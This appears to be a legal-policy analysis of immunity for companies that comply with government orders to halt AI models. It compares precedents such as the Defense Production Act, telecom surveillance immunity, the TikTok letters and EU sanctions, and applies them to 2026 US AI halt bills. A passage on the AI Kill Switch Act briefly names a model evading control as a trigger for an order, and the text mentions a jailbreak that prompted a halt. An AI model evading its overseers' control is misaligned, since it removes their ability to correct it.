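The discharge matters most when the government makes a bank hand over money that it owes to someone else. In January 1981, President Carter ordered American banks to transfer Iranian assets as part of the agreement that freed 52 American hostages. Without protection, a bank that obeyed might have had to pay the same money again to Iran or to an American company with a claim on the assets. Carter's orders repeated the discharge clause, so the bank had to pay only once. The engineering company Dames & Moore, which had a claim against Iran, challenged the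 arrangement. The Supreme Court upheld it later that year, relying on the 1977 Act for the transfer of the assets.

The second part is more useful for an AI developer, which owes its customers a service rather than money. "Instruction, or direction" would easily cover a letter like Lutnick's. The provision would also protect a company that, in good faith and under time pressure, read the letter too broadly, just as it would protect a bank that froze an account because its owner had the same name as a sanctioned person. It would not protect a developer that used the order as a pretext to drop an unprofitable customer.

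Unlike section 707, the clause has no express rule for invalid orders. Its wording still suggests that a firm that honestly relied on an instruction would keep its protection if a court later found that the President had exceeded his powers. The clause is meant to let people rely on official instructions, and it would do little if they first had to predict the outcome of a constitutional case. A halt statute should remove the doubt by copying section 707's rule for invalid orders.

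A President could use the 1977 Act itself for some halts, such as stopping an American developer from serving customers in a hostile country. The Act fits much less well when a domestic company is training a model for domestic use. Congress also exempted the exchange of "informational materials" with foreign countries from the Act, and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. It is an open question whether the exemption covers access to an AI model, and a developer's lawyers would certainly raise it.

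#### Export controls

Lutnick's letter fell under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act has detailed provisions on licences, penalties and enforcement, and it exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary court review. But it appears to have no equivalent of the good-faith clause.

Export control law lacks a good-faith clause partly because of a historical accident. The previous export statute expired in 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents kept the export regulations in force under the 1977 emergency Act. A company that obeyed an export restriction in 2015 could therefore use that Act's good-faith clause as a defence if a customer sued. Congress gave export controls their own statute again in 2018 but did not include the clause. As a result, when Anthropic received Lutnick's letter, it had no such defence and could rely only on its contracts and the ordinary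 excuses of contract law.

### Immunity for the telephone companies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some communications without the court orders that federal law normally required, and telephone companies helped. In January 2006, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied documents about a locked room in San Francisco where, the customers alleged, equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA.

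AT&T argued that it should be immune because the government had asked for its help. Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case in July 2006, holding that no reasonable company could have thought the surveillance the customers described was legal. Dozens of similar suits followed. One of the federal privacy laws involved sets minimum damages of $1,000 per person, so a class of 10 million customers could have won $10 billion.

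Congress ended the suits in July 2008 by adding section 802 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A court had to dismiss a suit against a company for assisting an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certified one of several facts. For the Bush programme, the certificate had to establish that:

- the President had authorised the activity between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007,
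- its purpose was to detect or prevent a terrorist attack on the United States, and
- the Attorney General or an intelligence chief (or a deputy) had told the company in writing that the President had authorised it and that officials had determined it to be lawful.

The Attorney General could instead certify that a company had not helped at all. He could also show his evidence to the judge in secret, so customers might never learn which of these explanations had ended their case. The judge had to accept a certificate if "substantial evidence" supported it.

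The companies needed only an official's written statement that the surveillance was lawful, without having to show that it was. This protects firms well if an order turns out to be invalid, but it also gives officials a way to make an unlawful request attractive. The companies also had more choice than a developer under a halt order has. Qwest, another telephone company, reportedly refused to take part without proper legal authority.

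Walker dismissed the suits in June 2009. The customers appealed, arguing that Congress had let the Attorney General decide which lawsuits would survive and had taken away their claims without a fair hearing. In December 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the dismissal. It held that Congress had given the Attorney General a clear enough standard and had left judges a real, though limited, role. The judges also thought it important that the customers could still sue the government, and revived one such suit, *Jewel v. NSA*, on the same day. The Supreme Court declined to hear the telephone customers' case in 2012.

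*Jewel* went on for another decade and failed because courts accepted that the evidence was too secret to use. The option of suing the government had made the immunity look fairer, but it gave the customers no remedy. The same option would justify immunity for AI developers only if a customer's suit against the government had a realistic chance of success.

#### Certificates after a halt

A certificate could work well in a halt, because the main facts would be simple and the government would know them. If such a procedure had existed in June, Anthropic could have asked the Commerce Department to certify that the order was binding, when it began and ended, and whether the department had accepted shutting down American accounts as a way to comply. A judge could then have dismissed a customer's suit within weeks, without anyone searching the company's internal messages.

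With a certificate, the government would be vouching for a company that had just done what it wanted. Officials might give certificates to cooperative developers and refuse them to a developer that obeyed the order but challenged it in court. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the government to issue a certificate with every halt order, and by letting a court issue one if officials refused.

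The telephone companies also waited more than two years for their protection, without knowing whether Congress would grant it. A developer deciding whether to switch off a model needs to know that same day whether the law will protect it from liability.

The same 2008 law also set rules for future surveillance, and these would be a better model for a halt statute than the law's famous retroactive immunity. Under section 702, the government can issue a written directive to a communications company. The company may challenge the directive before a special court, the government must pay the going rate for the company's help, and no one can sue the company for help it gives in accordance with the directive. Congress set these rules before the companies had to act, and it protected only what the directive required.

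### The TikTok letters

In April 2024, Congress passed a law against TikTok because of its Chinese owner, ByteDance. Unless ByteDance sold the American business, app stores could no longer distribute or update the app in the United States, and hosting companies could no longer support it. A company that broke the law faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user it helped reach the app. TikTok said it had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum for one company was about $850 billion.

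The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and it took effect two days later. On 20 January, his first day in office, President Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days. He repeated this instruction several times until investors took over most of the American business a year later.

Oracle resumed hosting TikTok around 19 January, relying on Trump's public assurance, but Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until February. The Justice Department wrote to all three companies and several others. Attorney General Pam Bondi assured the companies that they had not broken the law and would not incur liability, and wrote that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims it might have had against them. A Google shareholder obtained the letters through a freedom-of-information request, and they became public in July 2025.

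Congress had told Apple and Google to stop distributing TikTok, and these letters excused them for continuing. A halted developer needs the opposite, which is immunity for complying. Such immunity would have protected a hosting provider, for example, if it had cut TikTok off on 19 January and then been sued for breach of contract.

A letter also gives much weaker protection than a statute. The Attorney General can promise not to bring the government's own claims but cannot waive a customer's contract claim, which belongs to the customer. Even if Lutnick's June letter had assured Anthropic that nobody would hold it liable, an American customer could still have sued. Only Congress, or a court applying existing law, could have blocked that claim.

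Even the government may revive its claims. The letters did not change the statute, and a future Attorney General could argue that Bondi had no power to cancel an act of Congress or to forgive violations that had not yet happened. The government normally has five years to seek civil penalties, so claims over violations from early 2025 will not expire until early 2030, a year after Trump's term ends. Apple would answer that the government cannot fairly punish a company for relying on its written assurance. That argument is strong, but a company with billions of dollars at stake would prefer not to rely on it in court.

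Directors who rely on a promise not to prosecute could also face legal claims. Under *Massey*, they may not knowingly make a company break the law, and such a promise does not make the conduct legal. They could argue that they relied in good faith on the Attorney General's view of the law, and they would probably win. A halted developer's directors would still be in a stronger position, because the law itself would support their conduct.

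A letter could serve a narrower purpose during a halt. In June, the Commerce Department could have promised in writing not to penalise Anthropic for occasional mistakes if the company served only customers who had passed a particular identity check. This would have been an ordinary use of the department's discretion over its own penalties, and it might have let many American customers keep their service.

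### European sanctions

The European Union's rules divide their protections more carefully than the other laws do. Regulation 269/2014 freezes the assets of people and organisations the EU has listed for their part in actions against Ukraine. Two of its articles protect those who carry out the freeze, but they differ in whose claims they protect against.

Article 10 protects a firm, its directors and its employees from liability "of any kind" when the firm freezes or withholds assets in good faith, believing that the regulation requires it. They lose that protection if someone proves that the firm did so negligently. Suppose a bank blocks the account of a Paris dentist because he shares a name with a listed businessman. The bank has a defence if it checked the available details and the two men were hard to tell apart, but the dentist has a good case if the bank never compared their dates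 of birth.

Negligence under Article 10 means carelessness in applying the freeze, regardless of how the businessman came to be on the list. Under the same rule, customers affected by an AI halt could complain that a developer had shut off too many people for too long, but not that it should have built a safer model. The European rule would therefore have protected Anthropic less for its American shutdown than the PREP Act's rule for reasonable mistakes, particularly by the third week.

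Article 11 bars claims over contracts that the sanctions have affected, including claims for compensation or under a guarantee, but only if the claimant is a listed person or organisation, or somebody acting through or on behalf of one. The claimant must prove that the article does not apply. Courts can still review whether the failure to perform the contract was lawful.

A listed Russian firm, for example, cannot recover damages from a German company that agreed to build it a turbine but never delivered it. If the German company also cancelled a steel order with an Austrian supplier, Article 11 does not bar the supplier's claim, because the supplier is not on any list. Ordinary contract law determines who bears that loss.

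The developer of a model that the government wants to stop is in the Russian firm's position. An AI company's customers are in the Austrian supplier's position, since the government has nothing against them. If the government ordered a cloud provider to stop running a model, a rule like Article 11 would be useful because it would prevent the developer from suing the provider for obeying, while businesses that had done nothing to bring about the order would keep whatever claims they had. No American precedent makes this distinction as clearly.

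#### Courts in other countries

The European rules have also shown that an immunity gives little protection in a foreign court. A German bank in the UniCredit group had guaranteed part of the work on a gas plant for a Russian company, RusChemAlliance. Sanctions stopped the work, and RusChemAlliance demanded about €443 million under the guarantees. UniCredit refused, relying on a similar no-claims article in a related EU regulation.

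RusChemAlliance then sued UniCredit in St Petersburg, although the guarantees provided for arbitration in Paris. English courts ordered RusChemAlliance to drop the Russian case, since English law governed the guarantees. A Russian court responded by threatening UniCredit with a €250 million penalty unless it got the English order lifted. In 2025 UniCredit, which had assets in Russia, asked the English court to lift the order it had won, and the court agreed.

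Relations between the United States and its allies are much better than that, and most foreign judges would take an American halt order seriously as a reason for not performing a contract. But they would still apply their own law or the law the parties had chosen. Lutnick's letter was meant to cut off foreign customers, so they are likely claimants in any similar halt. An American statute could protect a developer from their suits in California, but it could not require a court in Munich to dismiss them.

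### How the five laws compare

The telecom row describes the retroactive immunity of 2008, and the entries marked "probably" are readings of texts that do not settle the point.

| Law | Trigger | Protected persons | Barred claims | Exception | Effect of an invalid order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act § 707 | A rule, regulation or order under the Act (one appeals court added informal requests) | Anyone, including a firm affected by its supplier's compliance | Damages and penalties, but not product-injury claims as courts have read it | None in the text | Protection continues |
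| Defense Production Act § 708(o) | Emergency action under an approved voluntary agreement | Firms carrying out the agreement | Breach of contract; § 708(j) covers antitrust | The firm must still limit the damage | No express rule |
| Emergency economic powers clause | A regulation, instruction or direction under the 1977 Act | Anyone | Liability in any court for compliance | Bad faith | Protection probably continues |
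| Telecom immunity | The Attorney General's certificate | Companies that helped an intelligence agency, or that customers wrongly accused of helping | Civil suits over the assistance | No substantial evidence for the certificate | Protection continues if officials had told the company the programme was lawful |
| TikTok letters | A letter from the Attorney General | The companies that received one | The federal government's own claims, if the promise holds | A later Attorney General may dispute the promise | Does not arise, because the companies were disobeying a valid law |
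| EU Regulation 269/2014, Article 10 | Freezing or withholding assets in good faith | The firm, its directors and its employees | Liability of any kind | Negligence in applying the freeze | Protection probably continues |
| EU Regulation 269/2014, Article 11 | Sanctions that affect a contract | Anyone facing a claim under that contract | Claims by listed persons and those acting for them | Other claimants can still sue | No express rule; courts may review the non-performance |

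## What do the US bills on halting AI say about liability?

Neither of the two House bills that would let the government halt an AI model protects firms from private lawsuits for complying with a halt order or compensates anyone for the resulting losses. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, borrows an immunity from the PREP Act but gives it to the outside experts who check a developer's safety measures.

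Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, the same day with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

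| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds | An incident has occurred, such as a model evading control or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage |
| Duration | No end date | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary can renew |
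| Challenge | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Application for a hearing within 10 days; court review once there is a final order |
| Maximum penalty for defying the order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if willful |
| Immunity for obeying | None | None |
| Compensation | None | None |

Both bills were still under consideration in mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

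### The AI Kill Switch Act

Homeland Security could not have used this bill to halt Fable 5 in June, because the jailbreak was not the kind of incident the bill requires. An order under the bill would mean the government had decided that a model had misbehaved. Customers would cite that decision as evidence that the developer was at fault and had lost its excuse for not performing its contracts.

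The developer would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (the records of how it ran). The bill exempts nonpublic information given to the department from freedom-of-information requests, but a customer's lawyer could still ask a court to make the developer produce its own copies.

Some of the bill's other requirements would help both sides. The developer must, as far as practicable, tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them. Under contract law, sellers are already expected to give prompt notice of a shortfall. The developer must also confirm to the department that it has carried out the order, and the department must check. That confirmation would be useful evidence in a contract case, although the bill does not require a judge to accept it. Congress did require judges to accept the telecom certificates.

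Before any emergency, the department would have to require large AI companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. A developer that never built such a tool might have to shut out everyone to stop one dangerous account. Its other customers could then argue that the developer's breach of the law caused the wider shutdown. This requirement would not solve Anthropic's problem in June, because the bill does not require companies to check nationality.

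The department must also consider requiring companies to be able to switch model-dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This could reduce customers' losses, while immunity would only determine who bears them.

A cloud company could also receive an order. The bill covers any company that operates an advanced AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through an online service, if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A large reseller of Claude might qualify. But if only the developer received an order, the reseller would have no order of its own to rely on when customers complained.

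### A halt under the FRONTIER Act

The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgment that the risk was imminent. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. A final order would need a written finding that states its factual basis, and the Secretary would have to publish it, with redactions where necessary.

Customers and investors would learn far more from a published finding than they did from Lutnick's letter. If the finding described dangerous test results that the developer had hidden, investors would have the disclosure missing from an unexplained order. A finding that the developer had acted carefully would help the developer.

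The halt could also last much longer than June's, since a provisional order followed by one final order could run for 135 days. At the $3 billion a year in the earlier example, the developer would owe about $1.1 billion for computing capacity over that period, and the bill would not suspend that debt. The order would also cover modified versions of the model unless it exempted them, so a bank that had paid for a customised version could lose that too.

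Section 9 prevents states from imposing new duties on developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable state laws, which include ordinary contract law, so a customer in California would keep its claim for breach of contract.

A developer could reply that a state court cannot hold it liable for failing to do something a federal order prohibited, because federal law generally prevails when a company cannot obey both. This is a good argument for the part of a shutdown that the order required, but contract law already excuses most of that. It would not help a developer that also cut off customers the order did not cover.

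### What section 8(d)(2) means for cloud providers

An order takes effect when Commerce serves it on the developer. Section 8(d)(2) also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone with "actual notice" who acts "in concert or participation" with them in the restricted activity. Federal courts use similar words to decide who must obey an injunction. Those words generally cover people who help the named party do what the judge has prohibited, but not people acting independently.

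If Commerce orders a developer to withdraw a model, a cloud company that also sells the model on its platform risks fines for helping the developer supply it after learning of the order. The cloud company would be in a better position in disputes with its own customers than Anthropic's resellers were in June, because it could cite an order that binds it directly.

The cloud provider is less protected against claims by the developer. A provider that rents out whole machines may not know which model is running on them. If the provider cuts off the developer's entire account to be safe, the developer could sue over the loss of machines it was using for other models. The PREP Act protects health workers who make reasonable mistakes, but the bill has no similar protection.

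The cloud provider also has few ways to find out what it must do. Only the developer can apply for the expedited hearing or ask Commerce to lift the order. Commerce does not have to publish provisional orders or send them to cloud providers, so a provider might first learn of one from the developer or news reports. A halt statute could fix this by requiring Commerce to notify known providers and answer their questions in writing.

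Section 8(d)(2) could also reopen the dispute over who pays for idle machines. In the 45-day example, whichever company received the order had to pay the $370 million computing bill, but one FRONTIER order could bind both the developer and the supplier. The developer would say that the supplier was legally unable to run the model, and the supplier would reply that its machines were available for other work. The supplier's argument is stronger if it rented out general capacity, while the developer's is stronger if both sides had understood that the machines were for one particular training run.

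### Obeying an order that the government had no power to give

Section 8(l) makes this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other federal action on that ground is "unenforceable". The developer may ask the federal district court in Washington to declare the action unlawful or to block it, but section 8(l)(3) does not provide damages.

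This rule protects developers from officials, but it could hurt a developer that obeys them. If the bill became law, a later Commerce Secretary might send another Friday-evening letter threatening penalties under export law. If the developer withdrew its model within 90 minutes, a customer could sue, arguing that the developer had no duty to comply because Congress had made such letters unenforceable.

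If the contract allows suspension when the law requires it, the customer would have a reasonable argument, since an unenforceable letter arguably requires nothing. A force majeure clause that lists "governmental action" would protect the developer better, because even an unlawful letter is a government action. Contract law's excuse for obeying an invalid order would be less certain, because it requires an honest belief that the order is valid, and the developer's lawyers would know about section 8(l).

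The developer would probably still win, because it could not easily tell whether section 8(l) applied. Whether it applied depends on the officials' reasons, and Lutnick gave almost none. If they wanted to keep the model from a foreign military and saw no imminent catastrophe, their letter might be enforceable. A company facing criminal penalties should not have to guess correctly in 90 minutes. A clause like section 707 of the Defense Production Act would remove the doubt.

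Orders that do follow the section 8 procedure can raise a similar problem. Except on constitutional claims, courts may not review a provisional order until there is a final order. If the provisional order expires after 45 days without a final order, a court might never rule on whether it was lawful. The bill does not specify whether a customer could raise that question in a contract suit.

### Immunity for the verifiers

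The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety measures. Section 5(q) makes these verifiers immune from "all claims for loss caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" a catastrophic risk that materialises in a model they assessed. The quoted immunity wording is verbatim from the PREP Act.

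The only exception is a federal suit for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. Section 5(q) uses the PREP Act's definition of that term, which requires intentional wrongdoing, without justification, in disregard of a very great risk. The claimant must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence. Discovery cannot begin until the verifier has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request. A verifier that acted consistently with the Act and with Commerce's regulations, guidelines and recommendations has not committed willful misconduct.

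Suppose a verifier carelessly approves a model that then helps someone release a pathogen, and 200 people die. Their families could not sue the verifier for carelessness, but they could still sue the developer, which gets no such immunity. The bill's procedure is somewhat easier on them than the PREP Act's, since they could use any appropriate federal district court and would not need a three-judge panel or a sworn statement from a doctor. However, the bill has no compensation fund.

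Section 5(q) therefore gives immunity for the underlying harm but, on a natural reading, not for losses from a halt. Suppose a verifier reports an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce, as the bill requires within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion. Commerce halts the model for 45 days, and it then turns out that the verifier made a mistake in its tests. Because no catastrophe has occurred, section 5(q) would not bar the developer from suing the verifier for losses from the halt.

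The verifier would therefore have more protection if it missed a real danger than if it raised a false alarm. It would have other defences, including the duty to report and any liability cap in its contract with the developer. The developer's customers would struggle to sue the verifier, since their losses would be purely financial. But the gap is odd in a bill that relies on verifiers to raise the alarm, and Congress could close it by extending the immunity to good-faith reports.

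The bill gives immunity to verifiers but not to firms that obey a halt order. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* does not mention the immunity, so the reason has to be inferred from the rest of the bill. The drafters seem to have worried that there would be too few verifiers. The duty to hire one starts only a year after Commerce licenses a verifier with room for clients, and a government watchdog must report every year on capacity and barriers to entry. A small testing company might refuse the work if one mistake could bring a billion-dollar lawsuit. Congress protected vaccine makers for much the same reason. That reason does not extend to developers, because they cannot refuse a halt order.

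The bill's parent package, the Great American AI Act, also ties liability protection to voluntary action. Obernolte and Trahan published it in June as a discussion draft. It would extend liability protections that encourage companies to voluntarily share information about cyber threats, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act by reference, which carries a small risk. If Congress repealed the PREP Act, as Massie's bill proposes, courts would have to decide whether the definition still applied. It probably would, because a reference to a specific section usually adopts the text as it stood when the reference was enacted, but repeating the definition in full in the FRONTIER Act would avoid the dispute.

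### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

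Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its risk threshold "does not absolve companies of liability". He was probably thinking mainly of damage caused by AI, but common law also includes most of the contract law that governs AI services. If his description is right, customers would therefore keep their contract claims over a halt.

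A judge's order would strengthen a developer's defence because few customers could argue that compliance was voluntary. According to Cimino, the aim is to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and "insufficient safeguards". But a judge's finding that the safeguards were insufficient could weaken the defence, because it would be powerful evidence in a customer's suit. If the developer had fully contested the point and lost, it might not be allowed to dispute it again. An emergency ruling after a short hearing would usually be too provisional to prevent a second challenge.

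A developer wrongly halted by a court order would not normally receive compensation. A private company that obtains a preliminary injunction must usually post security, from which the other side can recover if the injunction was wrong, but the federal rules exempt the government from this requirement.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. According to his *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thought the draft's shutdown power was weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, but accepted that some people who did not trust the executive branch might reasonably want a weaker power. Mowshowitz is right about speed, since some emergencies leave no time for a contested hearing. But officials acting alone and in a hurry will issue more mistaken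 orders, so a bill that gives them this power has more need of a rule protecting firms that obeyed an invalid one.

Anthropic's draft would not necessarily prevent a repeat of what happened in June. Cimino wrote that the draft does not replace export controls, so Commerce could presumably still send a letter like Lutnick's, and Anthropic would be no better protected against claims from its customers.

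### The Senate talks and a proposed ban

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it the following week. Days later, Reuters reported that the terms were still under debate (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model, and limits on state laws about certain AI risks. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.

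Two of these ideas could affect liability even without an immunity clause. A federal duty to take reasonable steps would give customers a standard for arguing that a developer's own conduct led to a halt. If the final wording covered private negligence suits, the limits on state law could instead free developers from liability for harm their models had caused, which is a separate matter from obeying a halt order.

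Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities. Sanders has proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Under a ban, the statute itself would require developers to stop, without a separate order. An immunity that covers only compliance with "orders" would not protect them, so it should also cover compliance with statutes and regulations.

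Liability protection might also need to cover orders from state courts. According to thezvi, eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an injunction against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure restricts only federal officials, so it would not stop a state court from granting the injunction.

### Has anyone asked for protection?

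The public debate over these bills has focused on issues other than protection for firms that obey a halt order. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for binding federal standards, independent evaluations and room for stricter state laws, but did not mention such protection (ARI, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock objected mainly to the Great American AI Act's effect on state laws. Obernolte promoted the FRONTIER Act as giving developers "clear rules of the road", but the sponsors' summary does not cover what happens to a developer's contracts during a halt.

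Anthropic's silence is the most interesting because it is the company that had to shut down its models in June. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model should be "guarded against abuse", which is a concern about the government rather than customers' lawsuits. Anthropic may think its contracts already protect it well enough, and for most customer claims they do. It may also have thought it was a bad time to request any kind of immunity, when Cimino was having to assure critics that the draft did not let AI companies escape liability.

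## What conduct should cost a firm its protection?

A firm should lose its protection for anything the halt order did not require it to do. Carelessness before the order should not make the firm liable for stopping, but the firm should still have to pay for the damage the carelessness itself caused. The PREP Act's exception for willful misconduct would not ensure either kind of liability, because it would leave a business that lost only money unable to sue.

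### Four possible limits

| Limit | Rule | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Willful misconduct | A firm is immune unless it intentionally did wrong, without justification and in disregard of a very great risk, and so killed or seriously injured someone | The claimant, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Gross negligence | A firm is immune unless it was extremely careless, either before the order or in carrying it out | The claimant, on the usual "more likely than not" standard |
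| Good faith | A firm is immune for what it honestly believed it had to do to obey | The firm, on the usual standard |
| Required act | A firm is immune for what the order required and for nothing else | The firm, on the usual standard |

The **willful misconduct** exception in the PREP Act would work poorly in a halt statute. It requires a death or serious injury, but the US health department reads the Act's immunity as also covering contract claims, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Immunity from Liability Under the US PREP Act for Medical Countermeasures*. If a halt statute copied both rules, a developer could use a halt as cover to cut off a competitor's account out of spite, and the competitor would have no claim.

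Congress could drop the injury requirement. The competitor could then sue, but it would still need clear and convincing evidence of a wrongful purpose.

**Gross negligence** is a more familiar limit. OpenAI's and CoreWeave's contracts already exclude liability for lost profits, with an exception for gross negligence. Federal law also protects volunteers from lawsuits, but not if they cause harm through gross negligence, through willful, criminal or reckless misconduct, or through "a conscious, flagrant indifference" to the victim's rights or safety (U.S. Code). But states define gross negligence differently. California courts look for a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct, while New York courts look for conduct closer to intentional wrongdoing. A halt statute would need its own definition, or a developer could keep its immunity in one state and lose it in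 another.

**Good faith** depends on what the firm believed, so the firm should have to prove it. The standard suits a firm that has 90 minutes to read a letter. But disputes over belief can take as long as disputes over fault. An honest firm also keeps its protection even if it made no effort to find out what the order meant.

**The required-act test** is the easiest to apply early in a case. A judge can compare the order with what the firm did, without searching its messages or reviewing its old safety tests. But officials write emergency orders quickly and may not say how a firm should carry them out, so "required" has to include any step the firm had to take to comply.

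### How each limit would work in five cases

The table's entries for willful misconduct and gross negligence are based on an assumed immunity as broad as the PREP Act's, covering any loss related to a halt order.

| Case | Willful misconduct | Gross negligence | Good faith | Required act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The developer's negligence led to the order | Keeps protection | Loses it only if the negligence was gross | Keeps it, unless causing the order counts as bad faith | Keeps it |
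| (b) The firm shuts off more users than the order covers | Keeps it | Keeps it, unless it made almost no effort to reconnect the others | Keeps it while it honestly believes it has no alternative | Keeps it only while it has no workable alternative |
| (c) It cuts off a hospital abruptly when an orderly transfer was possible | Keeps it against the hospital; an injured patient must prove willful misconduct | Probably loses it if it knew that patients depended on the model | Keeps it if it honestly thought the order allowed no delay | Loses it |
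| (d) A court later holds the order invalid | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it, unless it knew the order was invalid | Unclear unless the statute settles the point |
| (e) The firm stops at a request, or of its own accord | Has none, because there is no order | Has none | Has it only if it honestly mistook the request for an order | Has none |

#### Shutting off too many users

A good-faith test and the required-act test would both have protected Anthropic on the evening of 12 June 2026, but they would differ by the third week. A company that never looked for a way to check its users' nationality could still honestly believe that none existed, so the good-faith test would still protect it. Under the required-act test, it would have to show what it had tried, which would give it a reason to keep looking.

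This problem may become more common if officials write narrower orders. In November 2026, California published recommendations that would let the state halt AI models immediately. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that remove the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The plan still needs the legislature's approval. If an order required a developer to block only one capability, and the developer switched off the whole model because that was easier, it would have gone well beyond the order.

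#### Cutting off a hospital

Suppose an order gives a developer 24 hours to withdraw a model, and the developer cuts off every customer after ten minutes. A hospital was using the model to sort brain scans by urgency. It spends $400,000 on emergency staff, and a stroke patient whose scan waited too long suffers permanent brain damage.

The patient's injury would be serious enough for the PREP Act's exception, but the patient would also have to prove that the developer had a wrongful purpose, and haste does not qualify. The hospital could not use the exception at all. Under the required-act test, the developer would not be immune from either claim, because the order gave it a day to arrange a transfer. If the order had required an immediate shutdown, the developer would be immune from both claims, and the hospital's complaint would be against the officials who allowed no time for a transfer.

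Congress could also exclude physical injury from the immunity, as it did for people who help clean up oil spills. Marine Link quotes that provision, which protects anyone who acts as the President directs, except the party responsible for the spill. The protection does not cover personal injury, wrongful death, gross negligence or willful misconduct.

Customers can also prepare for an abrupt cutoff. Spencer Fane advises them to require a documented migration plan and a tested backup from their AI suppliers. A halt statute should leave these promises enforceable to the extent that the order allows the supplier to keep them.

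#### Obeying an invalid order

Offshore drilling companies faced this problem in 2010. In April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill from a well owned mainly by BP. *In Re* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, recounts the government's response. On 28 May the Interior Secretary suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. On 22 June a federal judge blocked the suspension because he could not see how the Secretary's findings justified such a broad halt. On 12 July the Secretary issued a second order with the same scope and fuller reasons, and lifted it in October.

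A driller that obeyed the first order stopped for 25 days under a probably unlawful measure. No order was in force for the next 20 days, but the driller might reasonably have hesitated to restart. A halt statute should protect the driller for the first period and give it a reasonable time to resume in the second. The required-act test does not clearly do either, because a customer can argue that an invalid order requires nothing. Congress would have to add an express rule, as it did in section 707 of the Defense Production Act.

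This is especially important under California's plan, because orders would take effect at once and developers could then ask a court to block them. Whenever a court blocked an order, a firm would already have obeyed it for some time.

#### Stopping before any order

None of the four limits deals well with a firm that stops early, because each is an exception to an immunity that exists only once there is an order. California's shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system themselves, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The immunity could therefore reward the wrong developer, since a responsible one would stop its model without an order and get no protection, while one that refused to stop until ordered would be immune from its customers' claims.

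Requests are also likely to be common. President Trump's June 2026 executive order created a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release and expressly rejected mandatory licensing, as Spencer Fane explains. Officials who find a problem during that review may only be able to make a request.

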